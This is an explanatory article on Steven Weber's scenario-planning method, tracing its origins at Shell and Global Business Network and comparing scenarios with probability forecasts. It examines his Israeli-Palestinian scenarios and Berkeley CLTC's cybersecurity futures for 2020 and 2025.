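# Steven Weber's scenario planning for technology and security

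## Scenario planning and how Steven Weber came to it

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can predict with confidence. A group writes a small set of contrasting stories about how the world might develop over the next several years, then works out how its plans would fare in each. Steven Weber, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has advised governments and companies with this method for more than thirty years. In 2015 he founded Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), which applies it to computer security. In one of the center's scenarios for 2020, people have come to assume that thieves will steal their personal information. The Hewlett Foundation called this a "new normal" when it interviewed Weber in 2016.

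A point forecast on the same subject would give one outcome, for example that criminals will steal the records of 500 million people in 2020. A probability forecast would give the chance of a defined event, such as a 70 percent chance that the thefts pass 500 million by the end of that year. When the year is over, anyone can compare the point forecast with the count. The usual way to grade the probability forecast is the Brier score, where zero is perfect. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). The 70 percent forecast would score 0.09 if the thefts passed 500 million and 0.49 if they did not.

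A scenario is a reasoned story of how causes could combine to produce one plausible future. Its writers offer it as one of a set, not as a prediction, so CLTC published the "new normal" beside four different futures and did not claim that any of them would happen. Weber told the Hewlett Foundation that each scenario has explicit causal claims at its core. Readers can dispute those claims in advance, but a scenario is much harder to grade afterwards than a prediction.

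### From Shell to Global Business Network

*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the 1950s, when the French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, began to use it. Herman Kahn, a defence strategist notorious for arguing that a country could survive thermonuclear war, later took it to business. In December 1969 his think tank, the Hudson Institute, started a study of the future of the corporation.

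Companies had reasons to consider scenario planning. Fosbrook (2017) recounts in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* that many planners had lost faith in forecasts that extended recent figures for output, spending and energy use but left out political and social upheaval. Energy companies had invested heavily in chemicals and nuclear power in the 1960s because forecasts predicted growth, and they ended up with more plant capacity than they could use.

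At the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, the planner Pierre Wack decided that scenarios had to influence how the managers making the decisions thought. Scearce and Fulton (2004), in *What If?*, credit his team's work with letting Shell anticipate the Arab oil embargo of 1973 and, later, the fall in oil prices in the 1980s. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, give a less flattering account. Shell's first scenarios, from about 1970, included one in which the price of oil tripled, but the company ignored them because a small group of planners in London had written them without involving enough of its top leaders. Senior managers had more ownership of later scenarios, which were far more influential but perhaps less farsighted. Shell then failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989.

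The less flattering version is easier to believe, because Scearce and Fulton were writing a guide for a consultancy that sold scenario planning. Schoemaker and Phadnis also recommend the method, so they had no motive to play down its most famous success. If Schoemaker and Phadnis are right, a good guess about oil did little for Shell until its leaders had worked through the story themselves.

That consultancy was Global Business Network (GBN). According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2014), its co-founder Peter Schwartz had learned the method at SRI International, a Californian research institute, and then at Shell's London offices in the early 1980s. Schwartz and his associates set up GBN near San Francisco in 1988, and it trained thousands of people. Schwartz's book *The Art of the Long View* became the standard text. Millett thinks the method suffered because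 Schwartz, who had a flair for drama, made scenarios more entertaining and put less hard analysis into them. Fosbrook similarly writes that in the mid-1980s companies came to rely on the charisma of the people who presented the scenarios.

According to Scearce and Fulton, GBN's facilitators first interviewed an organisation's leaders with open questions, such as what they would most like to know about the next ten years. The answers brought out the "official future", the one the group already took for granted. That future can be badly wrong. In the late 1980s, for example, most American community foundations, which manage charitable funds for local donors, did not foresee that financial firms such as Fidelity would enter the same business and become serious competitors.

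The group then lists outside forces that could upset the official future, and ranks them by importance and by uncertainty. In the simplest version, it takes two forces that rank high on both and draws them as crossing axes. If one axis runs from smaller to bigger government and the other from a weak to a strong economy, the four corners are four different worlds. Bigger government with a strong economy might bring a generous safety net. Smaller government with a weak economy might bring crumbling services, but also local invention out of necessity. The group writes a story for each corner that starts in the present and shows how the world got there.

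Then it tests its plans by having participants imagine working in each scenario and ask what they would do today to prepare for it. Actions that make sense in every scenario carry little risk, unlike those that would work in only one. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a chemical producer, Alchemy, that tested its Asia-Pacific supply chain against four scenarios in about 2011. By mid-2014 the projects that suited most of the scenarios had gone ahead smoothly, and the company was suspending those that suited only one.

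Stewart Brand, a writer whom GBN employed, saw a limit to all such stories. "Fiction has to be plausible; reality doesn't," he wrote in *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999), in a passage that the website Centauri Dreams reprints. He argues from a hypothetical case in which each of a group's four scenarios has a 10 percent chance of coming true, and the other 60 percent is spread evenly over ten thousand developments that nobody would bother to study. Each of those developments has only a 0.006 percent chance, but it is more likely than not that one of them will happen.

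In *Thinking Historically about the Future*, Gilman (2026), a historian who has written a book with Weber, accepts that a scenario must seem plausible now, because otherwise people will not take it seriously enough to think it through. But the future that actually happens may have seemed plausible to no one beforehand. He doubts that many people in the weeks before the attacks of September 11, 2001 would have believed a description of the world of 2026. Readers therefore should not assume that a set of scenarios includes the actual future. Gilman values the exercise because it widens what people are prepared to consider.

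### Weber's link to GBN

Weber came to scenario planning from academic political science. He studied medicine and political science at Stanford, joined the Berkeley faculty in 1989 and wrote an early book on arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. SourceWatch's *Steven Weber* quotes 2004 text from his Berkeley web page that describes him as a member of GBN and a consultant to government agencies on risk and forecasting. ITIF's *Steven Weber*, a biography from about 2007 on the Washington think tank's website, lists him as a GBN member too. Weber also consulted for GBN on the world economy and its politics.

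GBN's members were not necessarily its employees, because it was a network of organisations, practitioners and futurists as well as a firm. Brand was on its payroll, but the biographies do not describe Weber as a founder or employee. They also give no date for his joining, so it is unclear whether he learned the method from GBN or joined because he already used it. He shared its vocabulary by the late 1990s. *Five Scenarios of the Israel-Palestinian Relationship in 2002* (Stein, Barnett and colleagues, 1998), which Weber wrote with thirteen other scholars, refers to the "official future", critical uncertainties and wild cards, much as GBN's guide does.

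### The seven steps

Weber set out the method in a 1997 article, *Prediction and the Middle East Peace Process*, and Stein and colleagues restate it as seven steps. The examples here are about an imaginary hospital group that wants to protect its patients' data over the next five years.

1. Identify the driving forces. A driving force is a cause, such as a technology, a market or a policy, that shapes how the subject develops. For the hospitals these might include the price that criminals pay for medical records, privacy law, the number of networked devices on the wards and the supply of security staff.

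2. Specify the predetermined elements, the developments that the group will treat as settled in every scenario. Hospitals keep expensive scanners for many years, so the group can assume that some of its machines will still run outdated software in five years' time.

3. Identify the critical uncertainties. These are driving forces that are both highly important and highly uncertain. The old scanners matter a great deal but nobody doubts that they will be there, so they do not qualify. Whether insurers will go on covering ransom payments does, because the answer would change what attackers can earn and nobody knows it.

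4. Develop scenarios with clear plots, in which each event helps to cause the next. Insurers stop covering ransoms, and hospitals can no longer pay. Gangs that used to lock up records begin to sell them instead. Patients hear of it and start to hide things from their doctors.

5. Extract early indicators for each scenario. An early indicator is an observable event that would suggest that the scenario's causal story is under way. In this case it could be the day on which two large insurers strike ransom payments from their standard policies.

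6. Consider the implications, meaning what the group would need to do if a given scenario came about. Backups that attackers cannot reach over the network would help in almost any future. They would do nothing against the sale of stolen records, however, and for that the hospitals would have to encrypt their data or keep less of it.

7. Identify wild cards, events outside the main stories that would change the situation sharply if they happened. The company that stores the records of half the country's hospitals might go bankrupt overnight. The hospitals would not build their whole strategy around such an event, but they could decide in advance whom to call.

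Real projects are less orderly. By 1998 Stein and colleagues had taken only the first four steps, and not in sequence. GBN's guide divides similar work into five phases, the last of which is watching for indicators. Scearce and Fulton concede that organisations sometimes drop this phase when time is short. Dropping it weakens the exercise, because the indicators connect a scenario to events that anyone can observe.

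Weber later added a distinction between plot and story to the fourth step, and he credits it to Walter Parkes, the screenwriter and producer of the film *WarGames*. Weber explained to the Hewlett Foundation that plot is the logic, causality and evidence that research produces, while story is the narrative that moves people to act differently. He wants both in a scenario, and accepts a story only if its writers can defend its plot with logic and evidence. This is at least a partial answer to Millett's complaint about entertainment, though it depends on how strictly the writers apply the rule.

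### From political science to cybersecurity

Weber first developed these ideas for other scholars. In 1996 he contributed the chapter "Counterfactuals, Past and Future" to *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin's edited volume on reasoning about events that never happened. The articles of 1997 and 1998 were about relations between Israel and the Palestinians. In 2000 he wrote *God Gave Physics the Easy Problems* with Steven Bernstein, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein. The paper makes the general case for scenarios over point prediction in the study of world politics.

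Over the same years his research moved towards technology, with *The Success of Open Source* published in 2004, and his advisory work grew. According to his World Economic Forum biography, he has worked on scenarios with over a hundred companies and government organisations.

Weber combined the two lines of work at CLTC, which he founded with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation. In 2016 the center presented five scenarios for 2020, and in 2018 it presented another set for 2025.

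By 2025 Weber was a partner at Breakwater Strategy, an advisory firm in Washington, and still a professor at Berkeley. According to his author page at Technical.ly, he has also worked with technology firms, including Google and Microsoft, and taken research funding from them. So, like Schwartz, he has a commercial interest in the method he explains. His article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *Scenario Planning Amid Radical Uncertainty* (2025), is about conditions in which nobody can map the range of outcomes or their probabilities. According to the publisher's summary, he advises mapping the uncertainties "further than seems plausible", which partly answers Brand's objection.

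## When to use scenarios instead of a point forecast

In work from the 1990s to 2025, Weber has given five main reasons for using scenarios: politics has few reliable laws, nobody can quantify some kinds of uncertainty, attackers adapt to defences, people act on stories, and comparing several possible futures can show what holds in all of them. These are good reasons to distrust a point forecast, but they are weaker against a probability forecast, which already allows for other outcomes. Much of the disagreement about Weber's method comes from this difference between the two kinds of forecast.

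### Few reliable laws

*God Gave Physics the Easy Problems* (2000), by Weber and three colleagues, starts from the premise that physicists have dependable laws to predict from and students of politics do not. In *Social Science as Case-Based Diagnostics* (2007), Bernstein, Stein, Weber and Richard Ned Lebow complain that five decades of well-funded research on international relations had produced very little that anyone could use with confidence. Even the strongest findings, such as that neighbouring states are more likely to fight each other, are close to trivial and have important exceptions.

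Weber thinks that scholars who have no laws to predict from should reason forward, by starting from the present, asking what could happen next, and then asking what that would make more or less likely. Stein and colleagues called the results "chains of contingencies". One of their chains begins with an Islamist revolution in the Middle East. If it happens at some distance from Israel, for example in Saudi Arabia, Israel offers the Palestinians a state to strengthen their secular leaders. If it happens next door in Jordan, Israel is more likely to take back direct control of the West Bank. A general rule about how revolutions affect peace would miss this difference. The group also came to see its own "official future", a two-state solution, as much less likely after listing what would have to go right.

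*Comparing Political Futures*, a critique of scenario writing in political science, argues that scholars can predict some things, citing Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who correctly forecast the Iranian succession in the 1980s. But such successes mostly concern single decisions over short periods, and Weber's questions are usually broader.

The article's better objection is that a chain of contingencies is itself a series of small predictions. A 2007 set of scenarios for Russia included the forced removal of Moscow's mayor, longer presidential terms and new terrorist attacks in the city. All three happened, but the scenarios had made them part of the collapse of Vladimir Putin's regime, which did not collapse. Stein and colleagues expected some of their own links to fail in this way. They published their reasoning so that they could not misremember it later and could find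 out where it had gone wrong. That is a fair answer if someone later checks the reasoning against what happened.

### Risk and radical uncertainty

A car insurer does not know which customers will crash this year, but it has records of enough drivers to set a price. Weber calls this risk. Radical uncertainty begins when events fall so far outside past experience that such records no longer help. *The Politics and Science of Prevision* (Wenger, Jasper and Dunn Cavelty, 2020) traces this distinction to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated the "known chance" from the unknown.

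Weber's example in MIT Sloan Management Review is the American economy in the first half of 2025, when he thought the Trump administration was creating radical uncertainty. In April, the S&P 500 share index rose 9.5 percent one day and fell 3.5 percent the next. Walmart declined to give investors a first-quarter earnings forecast, while United Airlines published two very different profit forecasts for the second quarter. According to the publisher's summary of the article, leaders in this position tend to read too much into short-term signals or cling to false certainty because it relieves their anxiety. Weber wants them to write scenarios instead, which United's two forecasts somewhat resemble, although he lists them as a symptom of the uncertainty.

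Clients often ask Weber for the best-case scenario, and he always answers that there is no best or worst case, because every future that people make mixes good and bad. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a hospital group can work out which of its scenarios would cost it the most money. But the future with the fewest stolen records might be one in which patients no longer give their doctors sensitive information, and a group that had labelled that future "best case" might not notice the problem.

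### Can a unique event have a probability?

The main evidence against Weber on this point comes from forecasting tournaments. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition among five university teams, run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The questions were about one-off events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. Mellers and Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won every year. It gathered over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions from thousands of volunteers, some of whom it trained in probabilistic reasoning or put in teams. It then combined their answers with a formula that gave less weight to old forecasts and more to people who had done well before.

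The combined forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent 86 percent of the time. That may be less impressive than it sounds, because somebody who always answers "probably not" will also do well if most questions ask whether something dramatic will happen by a deadline. The comparison with professionals is more informative. The project's methods allowed amateurs to forecast 30 percent more accurately than intelligence analysts, even where the analysts had classified information.

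The researchers also tested whether precise probabilities were more informative than rough ones. If "63 percent" meant no more than "likely", rounding it should not reduce accuracy. Rounding forecasts to seven equal categories made the average Brier score about 10 percent worse for the best forecasters, but only 0.5 percent worse for untrained individuals. So the best forecasters, at least, could make fine distinctions about events that had no exact precedent.

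Katzenstein (2025), in the *Conclusion* to a book on uncertainty in world politics, doubts that probabilities can do this everywhere. He argues that people who start with different views of how the world works need not come to agree, however much new information they share. He also cites the US Federal Reserve, where members of the interest-rate committee made 360 forecasts for each of four economic quantities between 1992 and 1998. Fewer than 4 percent of the forecasts were exactly right. Requiring an exact match is a harsh test, since a forecast of 2.9 percent inflation is still useful if the actual figure is 3.0. It is also a test of point forecasts, so it does not count against the tournament results.

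The tournament results don't settle the argument against Weber, because his questions were of a different kind. IARPA needed questions about events that could be defined in advance and settled within a few years. In 2016 Weber wanted to know what would happen once people saw a stolen credit card number as a threat to their security rather than an annoyance for the bank. Nobody could score an answer to that, but parts of it make good forecasting questions, such as whether two large insurers will stop covering ransoms by a given date. Probabilities can therefore be useful for some events even when the future as a whole is radically uncertain.

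### Attackers adapt

Weber told the Hewlett Foundation that people who want a "moonshot" for cybersecurity forget that the moon "was not an intelligent adversary". Criminals change their methods when defences improve, and they have a strong incentive to disrupt cooperation among defenders. Customers make security harder by demanding new features up to and beyond the limit of what is technically possible. Weber concluded that defenders who only respond to the last attack will stay behind, however much they spend. He thought it was almost too late to secure the first mass wave of internet-connected devices, and suggested preparing for what would come after attackers had brought those devices down.

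A forecaster who extends the trend in thefts from the last five years assumes that the thieves will carry on as before. A scenario can include how they might adapt. For example, if hospitals install better backups, gangs may stop locking records and sell them instead. But forecasters can allow for adaptation too. The forecasting tournaments included questions about negotiations, where governments respond to each other. Mellers and colleagues found that the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts.

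The choice between scenarios and a point forecast depends largely on how quickly the defender can change course. A hospital can adjust its email filters every week, so it can follow a forecast and revise it. It cannot do that with a scanner it will keep for fifteen years, so before buying one it would do better to use scenarios to think through several rounds of attack and defence.

### Plot and story

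Weber borrows an example from Walter Parkes to show why research alone seldom moves anyone. In it, the plot is that a woman loses her baby, and the story is "Baby shoes, for sale, never worn." Weber thinks political decisions result from contests between stories, and that researchers who refuse to tell one will lose. CLTC therefore put invented newspaper articles into its scenarios for 2020. Weber offered them as examples of what readers would begin to see if the causes in the plot were at work, not as predictions.

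Scenarios can mislead because detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. Suppose insurers have a 40 percent chance of ending ransom coverage. If they do, there is a 50 percent chance that gangs turn to selling records, and if that happens, a 40 percent chance that patients start to hide things from their doctors. Each step sounds reasonable, but the whole story has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 8 percent. *Comparing Political Futures* makes the related criticism that imagined names and events imply more insight than the method can justify. Weber's defence is that readers can strip them away and examine the plot by itself, though busy readers may not bother.

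Leaving out the numbers can cause misunderstandings. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff gave a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs about a 30 percent chance of success. As Mellers and colleagues recount, they told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he allegedly took this to mean something better. A number might have prevented the misunderstanding, but Kennedy would still have needed a scenario's plot to see how the landing could fail.

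### What holds in every future

Weber also uses scenarios to look for insights that are likely to be true in any plausible future. CLTC drew ten of them from its five scenarios for 2020. One was that cybersecurity was about to become the "master problem" of the internet era, comparable to climate change. Another was that data security would matter more than device or network security. A planner can act on such an insight without knowing which future is coming, which is an advantage over a point forecast. However, "any plausible future" can only mean any future the group thought of. If the same people wrote all five scenarios, the common elements may simply reflect what those people already believed.

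Many decisions also depend on which future occurs. Suppose the hospital group can encrypt its old records for $10 million. In one of its four scenarios, gangs sell stolen records and the encryption saves $100 million. In the other three it saves nothing. If the probability of the first scenario is *p*, the expected saving is *p* × $100 million, so the encryption saves more than it costs on average only if *p* is above 10 percent. At 25 percent the group gains $15 million on average, and at 5 percent it loses $5 million.

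The scenarios do not supply *p*. Nothing in the method justifies giving each of the four a 25 percent chance, and their chances need not add up to 100 percent because the real future may resemble none of them. The group also has to estimate the probability of the right event. Encryption helps whenever gangs sell records, whether or not patients hear of it, so the relevant probability for deciding whether to buy is the 20 percent chance of the first two steps, not the 8 percent chance of the whole ransom story.

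Weber could answer that under radical uncertainty nobody knows *p*. The group must still decide whether to buy the encryption, and if it cares only about average costs, either choice is effectively a bet on whether *p* is above or below 10 percent. *War and Chance* (2019), a book on uncertainty in foreign policy, argues that sound choices sometimes logically require such an assessment. The group could instead choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, and pay $10 million to avoid losing $100 million. But under that rule it would make the same choice even if *p* were one in a million, and a hospital that applied the rule to every frightening scenario would soon run out of money.

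Weber's own collaborators used rough probabilities to choose their scenarios. Stein and colleagues started with sixteen possible outcomes for Israel and the Palestinians. They dropped the eight without violence because they judged them all unlikely, dropped three more for similar reasons, and wrote scenarios for the remaining five.

### "Something of a cop-out"

*Comparing Political Futures* criticizes scholars who write scenarios about a country without any decision in view. An expert who describes four futures for Russia and predicts none of them can hardly be wrong. The article compares such a set to a signpost at a crossroads that directs the traveller in all four directions. When one of the four futures comes close, though, advocates of the method tend to celebrate it as a successful prediction, as Shell's planners did with the oil shock.

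According to the same article, scenarios are appropriate when a company or government uses them to work on its own problem, so the criticism doesn't apply to most of Weber's advisory work. It applies more to the Israeli-Palestinian project, whose fourteen authors had no policy to decide, although they did promise to report on how their reasoning held up. CLTC's published scenarios are an intermediate case. Scholars, practitioners and policy people helped develop them, but most readers see only the finished stories and miss the discussion, which is the most valuable part according to the article.

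*Scenario analysis and political science*, a 2016 Oxford University Press blog post, defends academic scenarios as a source of research questions. At a 2006 workshop in Geneva, its authors' group presented a scenario in which a financial crisis spread from the United States to Europe. Many of those present called it impossible. The post plays down that the crisis then happened. It argues that a scholar who had taken the scenario seriously could have begun studying, for instance, whether societies under economic stress are more likely to reject refugees. The defence is sensible but would be more convincing with an example that had not come true.

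### Choosing a method

Wenger and colleagues associate calculated predictions with narrow questions about the near future, such as the risk of an earthquake, and narrative scenarios with broad questions about the distant future, such as what a country will be like in 2030. They found that officials much prefer the calculations, partly because the numbers look scientific, even when they are only estimates from a panel of experts. They recommend a better mix of the two.

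A forecast is the right tool for the hospital group when someone can define the event and the date, and there is evidence to update on. For example, the group could forecast whether a privacy bill will pass by December. The answer should normally be a probability, since a plain yes or no doesn't show how confident the forecaster is.

Scenarios suit questions that nobody can yet define precisely enough for a point forecast. For example, a group asking what privacy patients will expect from a hospital in ten years does not know which events would settle the question. The exercise should produce options and better questions, and the group should not infer the odds of each scenario from how many there are.

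A group considering an expensive commitment that would be worthwhile in only some futures needs both scenarios and a forecast. It can use scenarios to find the event that determines whether the commitment is worthwhile, here the sale of stolen records, and then ask forecasters how likely that event is. Their estimates need not be very precise. The group has reason to encrypt its records if the estimates fall between 15 and 30 percent, and reason not to if the estimates fall between 1 and 5 percent. If the estimates range from 5 to 20 percent, the group could encrypt its most sensitive records first and decide about the rest when it knows more.

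## How the scenarios are built and used

Between February 1997 and February 1998, Weber and thirteen other scholars met three times to work out what could become of Israel and the Palestinians by 2002. Some were Middle East specialists, while others were general theorists, modellers or scholars of how leaders make decisions. They chose a date far enough away for the outcome to be uncertain but close enough for them to check their reasoning later. Although they differed over theory, they all stressed domestic politics, especially who governed each side and how stable those governments were.

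### From sixteen outcomes to five

Stein and colleagues got their sixteen initial outcomes by combining four two-way variables: whether there would be violence, whether there would be a negotiated agreement, whether the Palestinians would control more territory than they held in 1997, and whether they would have an independent state or only autonomy.

The group first rejected the eight non-violent outcomes because nobody in it could see a way to reach any outcome without significant violence. It then rejected three of the eight violent outcomes, leaving five. In two of those three, Palestinian leaders signed an agreement that gave them no more land, which the group thought no Palestinian leader would do. In the third, the Palestinians gained both land and a state without an agreement. The group thought this very unlikely because Israel would have to withdraw, and would do so only as part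 of a deal.

| Scenario | Agreement | Territory | Palestinian status | One way it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | More | Independent state | A Labor government under Ehud Barak negotiates a two-state solution |
| 2 | Yes | More | Autonomy | A more stable Likud government offers a limited interim deal |
| 3 | No | Same | Independent state | The Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat declares independence and Israel tolerates it |
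| 4 | No | Same | Autonomy | The stalemate of 1997 continues, with more violence |
| 5 | No | More | Autonomy | Israel ends the talks and imposes its own terms |

A grid like this makes a group consider combinations it might never have thought of, such as a Palestinian state of disconnected enclaves that Israel deals with but does not recognise. The risk comes when the group decides what to drop. This group rejected one outcome on the assumption that Israel would not give up land without an agreement, yet kept scenario 5, in which Israel does just that. Three subgroups had written the scenarios separately, so such contradictions were half expected, and the next planned step was to look for them. The assumption was wrong, because Israel withdrew from Gaza without an agreement in 2005. If a reason for dropping one outcome would also rule out an outcome the group has kept, the group should reconsider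 what it dropped.

The two-state solution, the group's official future, won quick and strong support at the first meeting. When the members wrote down what this solution would require, they found four paths to it. In one, Iran developed a weapon so threatening that Israel no longer wanted to spend resources policing the Palestinians. In another, Israel made a warm peace with Syria. All four paths required the Palestinian leadership to remain secular and violence in the occupied territories not to rise much. In all four, Israel made only symbolic concessions in Jerusalem.

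The list made the group less confident in this outcome, but the authors also reported losing confidence in detailed predictions generally, so the list may have made them doubt any long story, not just this one. A group whose official future is unchanged after this stage should suspect that it has left out some conditions.

### What had happened by 2002

Arafat had committed to declaring independence on 4 May 1999, which would have begun scenario 3, but he did not do so. Later that month Barak won the Israeli election, as in one version of scenario 1. In that version he had a comfortable majority in parliament, but the real Barak lost his when coalition partners walked out just before the Camp David summit of July 2000, and the summit failed. The second intifada, a Palestinian uprising, began in September. In the spring of 2002, after a wave of suicide bombings, the Israeli army went back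 into most of the cities of the West Bank.

Scenario 4 comes closest to what happened. At the end of 2002 there was no final agreement and no Palestinian state, and Arafat still led an autonomous authority. Interim deals in 1998 and 1999 had given the Palestinians somewhat more land, as in scenario 2, but the Israeli army had since retaken control of much of it.

The plot of scenario 4 was wrong, however. The group assumed that violence would increase but stop short of constant attacks inside Israel, which they thought would create pressure to take back Palestinian areas. They also believed that the Israeli government had little desire to return to those areas. In fact the attacks did become constant and created that pressure, as the group had expected such attacks would, and Israel returned to the areas.

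The grid helps explain the mistake. Once the group had agreed that every outcome would be violent, the violence variable no longer distinguished the scenarios, even though the amount of violence could still vary enormously. Most of the stories then ruled out a large rise. The authors assumed that violence would not escalate in any version of scenarios 1 and 2, and that it would have stayed fairly low in scenario 5. If they had replaced "violence or no violence" with "limited or escalating violence", they would have had to consider a story about escalation. A group needs to redefine any variable that has the same value in every surviving scenario.

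The group took only four of the seven steps, so it also had no early indicators. It could have made one from the assumption in scenario 4 by counting attacks inside Israel each month and agreeing on a number at which the scenario would no longer hold.

*The Limits of Prediction*, an analysis of more than 10,000 Reuters news stories about Israelis and Palestinians from 1979 to 2005, found that statistical forecasts based on past patterns also made particularly large errors just after major events such as the two intifadas. Planners use scenarios because events can break from past patterns in this way, so the missing story about escalation is a serious gap.

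### Testing the reasoning separately

Donald Sylvan, one of the fourteen authors, later helped test the experts' reasoning separately from the five outcomes. In *Forecasting Israeli-Palestinian Relations*, Sylvan, Keller and Haftel (2004) turned the experts' arguments into a computer model of "if-then" rules. For example, one argument from 1998 could become the rule that if Islamists take power in Jordan, Israel takes back direct control of the West Bank.

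Sylvan and his colleagues found that the inputs that most affected the model were relations between Middle Eastern states, outside threats to Israel's existence, and domestic factors such as Israeli coalition politics. They then ran four tests against evidence and called the results "relatively solid". The model generally did better than the other forecasts they compared it with. Labor's return to power in Israel and the change in Jordan's behaviour after King Hussein died in 1999 also supported the model.

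Rules can be sound even when the scenarios fail to include what actually happens, because a rule covers only what would follow if something happened. Still, Sylvan was testing reasoning he had helped produce, so an outsider's test would be more convincing.

When Sylvan and colleagues asked the experts to look back, they rationalised their errors as experts had in other forecasting studies, although their forecasts had been better than many. Publishing the reasoning in 1998 had preserved the record but did not stop the experts from explaining away their mistakes. Experts who defend a failed rule and leave it unchanged have learned little from checking it.

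### Five futures for 2020

At the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Weber and his colleagues began with stories instead of a grid. According to the center's *Cybersecurity Futures 2020*, published in 2016, a group from universities, companies, nonprofits and governments started work in May 2015 and developed five prototype scenarios. The center and its graduate students then identified the most important and uncertain driving forces in those stories. Three students wrote the first drafts with guidance from Weber and two colleagues, and more than a hundred people contributed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will emotions be hackable?* names Weber as a co-author.

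In "The New Normal", where everyone expects thieves to steal their data, some people go offline and others publish their data before anyone can steal it. In "Omega", algorithms predict and can manipulate what a particular person will do, so attackers target people more than infrastructure. In "Bubble 2.0", advertising-funded internet companies collapse. Criminals and surviving firms compete for the failed companies' data, and unemployed data scientists become a security risk.

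The other two scenarios are about devices. In the "Intentional Internet of Things", governments use networked sensors to manage water, health care and climate change, while hackers tamper with the devices in ways that are hard to notice. In "Sensorium", wearable devices track their owners' emotions, which gives blackmailers and hostile governments something new to exploit.

Starting from stories gave CLTC a wider range of scenarios than two crossing axes would have, but readers cannot tell from the set what is missing. Readers of the Israeli-Palestinian grid can at least find the eleven discarded outcomes. CLTC anticipated this objection, saying it was not very useful to debate whether its scenarios covered every possibility or excluded one another. It did declare one omission, war between states in cyberspace, which it treated as a wild card, partly because others had already written scenarios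 about it.

Scenarios can overlap without anyone noticing. "Omega" and "Sensorium" both depend on companies and governments that understand individuals well enough to manipulate them, so testing a plan against both reveals less than testing it against two independent scenarios. If a plan succeeds or fails in two scenarios for the same reason, the writers should merge them or make them more different.

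#### News from the future

CLTC used invented documents as early indicators of its scenarios. In an article for the scenario "The New Normal", a woman in Maine remotely drives her cheating husband's car into a lake, and teenagers in Iowa City shut down their school's virtual classroom to avoid an exam. In a leaked memo for "Sensorium", the National Security Agency considers embarrassing foreign leaders by exposing their emotions.

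The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity advised readers to pay more attention to how the indicators differ between scenarios than to the exact examples. This is sound advice because an event that is about equally likely in two scenarios does little to show which one is under way. The car in the lake suits "The New Normal", but it would fit just as well in a world full of networked devices. Suppose a group thinks an event has a 60 percent chance in one scenario and a 50 percent chance in another. Seeing it should raise the odds of the first relative to the second by a factor of only 1.2. If the chances were 60 and 5 percent, the factor would be 12. People publishing their own data to beat the thieves is therefore a better indicator than the car, since they would have little reason to do it in the other four scenarios.

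CLTC also turned the stories into research questions. For "Sensorium," it listed what security researchers would wish they had been working on in 2016. The list included how to model the components of emotion in sensor data, and how to define the security of data by its effect on people's emotional states when the usual categories of medical, financial and national-security data no longer apply.

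#### Insights across the set

In an interview with the Hewlett Foundation, Weber said that data security would matter more than device or network security. This was one of the ten insights that he expected to hold in any plausible future. The published version makes this claim only for "some scenarios", and the next insight on the list is about the importance of device security. A planner who moved money from devices to data because of the interview would therefore be betting on some scenarios over others.

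To avoid this mistake, a group can test each insight against each scenario and look for one where it fails. An insight may also pass because it is vague. CLTC's first insight includes the claim that no technical or behavioural fix will stop people from creating insecurity. That is almost certainly true in all five scenarios, but it does not help anyone choose between two security budgets.

### Four futures for 2025

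CLTC developed its next set of scenarios in 2018 with the Institute for Public Research at CNA, an American non-profit research organisation. Merrill and Weber (2025) summarise the four scenarios in *Cybersecurity futures 2025*, a review of how the set held up.

In "Quantum Leap", governments try to stop the spread of quantum computers, as they do with nuclear weapons. They fail, and the technology reaches more countries and criminal networks. The major powers then consider sharing it with their allies, which would mean giving up some control in exchange for influence.

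"The New Wiggle Room" describes a future in which sensors and machine learning measure people so precisely that they remove the small ambiguities that let neighbours, employers and courts get along. People adopt several digital identities to get some ambiguity back, and nobody can easily verify who anyone is.

The scenario "Barlow's Revenge" is named after John Perry Barlow, who wrote a declaration of the internet's independence from governments. In it, after catastrophic security failures, some countries leave the internet to large technology firms and others make it an instrument of the state. Citizens have to accept the power of one or the other.

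In "Trust Us", companies hand their security to SafetyNet, an artificial intelligence that detects intrusions and repairs weaknesses in real time. Users can choose SafetyNet, which is safe but heavily monitored, or the old internet, which is more private but more dangerous.

In each story, people must give up one thing they value to get another. This suited the project's purpose of comparing reactions in different parts of the world. Almost everyone wants to be safe online, so a story that was simply frightening would have produced much the same reaction everywhere, but people differ more over what they would give up for safety.

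CLTC also gave workshop participants reasons to take each story seriously. For "Quantum Leap", one reason was that no law guarantees private companies a permanent lead over governments in new technology. If participants spend the day arguing about whether such a premise is possible, they never get to discuss the trade-off.

### Who would save the day?

CLTC held seven workshops on the scenarios in 2018. The project's 2019 slides, also called *Cybersecurity Futures 2025*, summarize the answers from several cities in a line or two each.

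| Question | Palo Alto | Munich | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will come in and save the day? | The large firms | Perhaps a citizens' movement, since Europe lacks the firms and distrusts governments here | The government, if things go badly wrong at all |
| Where does moving first matter most? | Machine learning, where expertise will preserve the US lead | Moving second is better, with machine learning that respects human values | Strong social ties matter more than any technological lead |
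| Who are the new criminals? | Governments will decide | Anyone who ignores people's obvious wish for privacy | Digital criminals who lose may turn to physical crime |

The Palo Alto and Singapore groups each relied on an institution they already had, but the Munich group had none. The Munich group's answer is the most useful of the three for planning, because a company selling a system like SafetyNet in all three places could not assume that its European customers would trust either the company or a government to run it.

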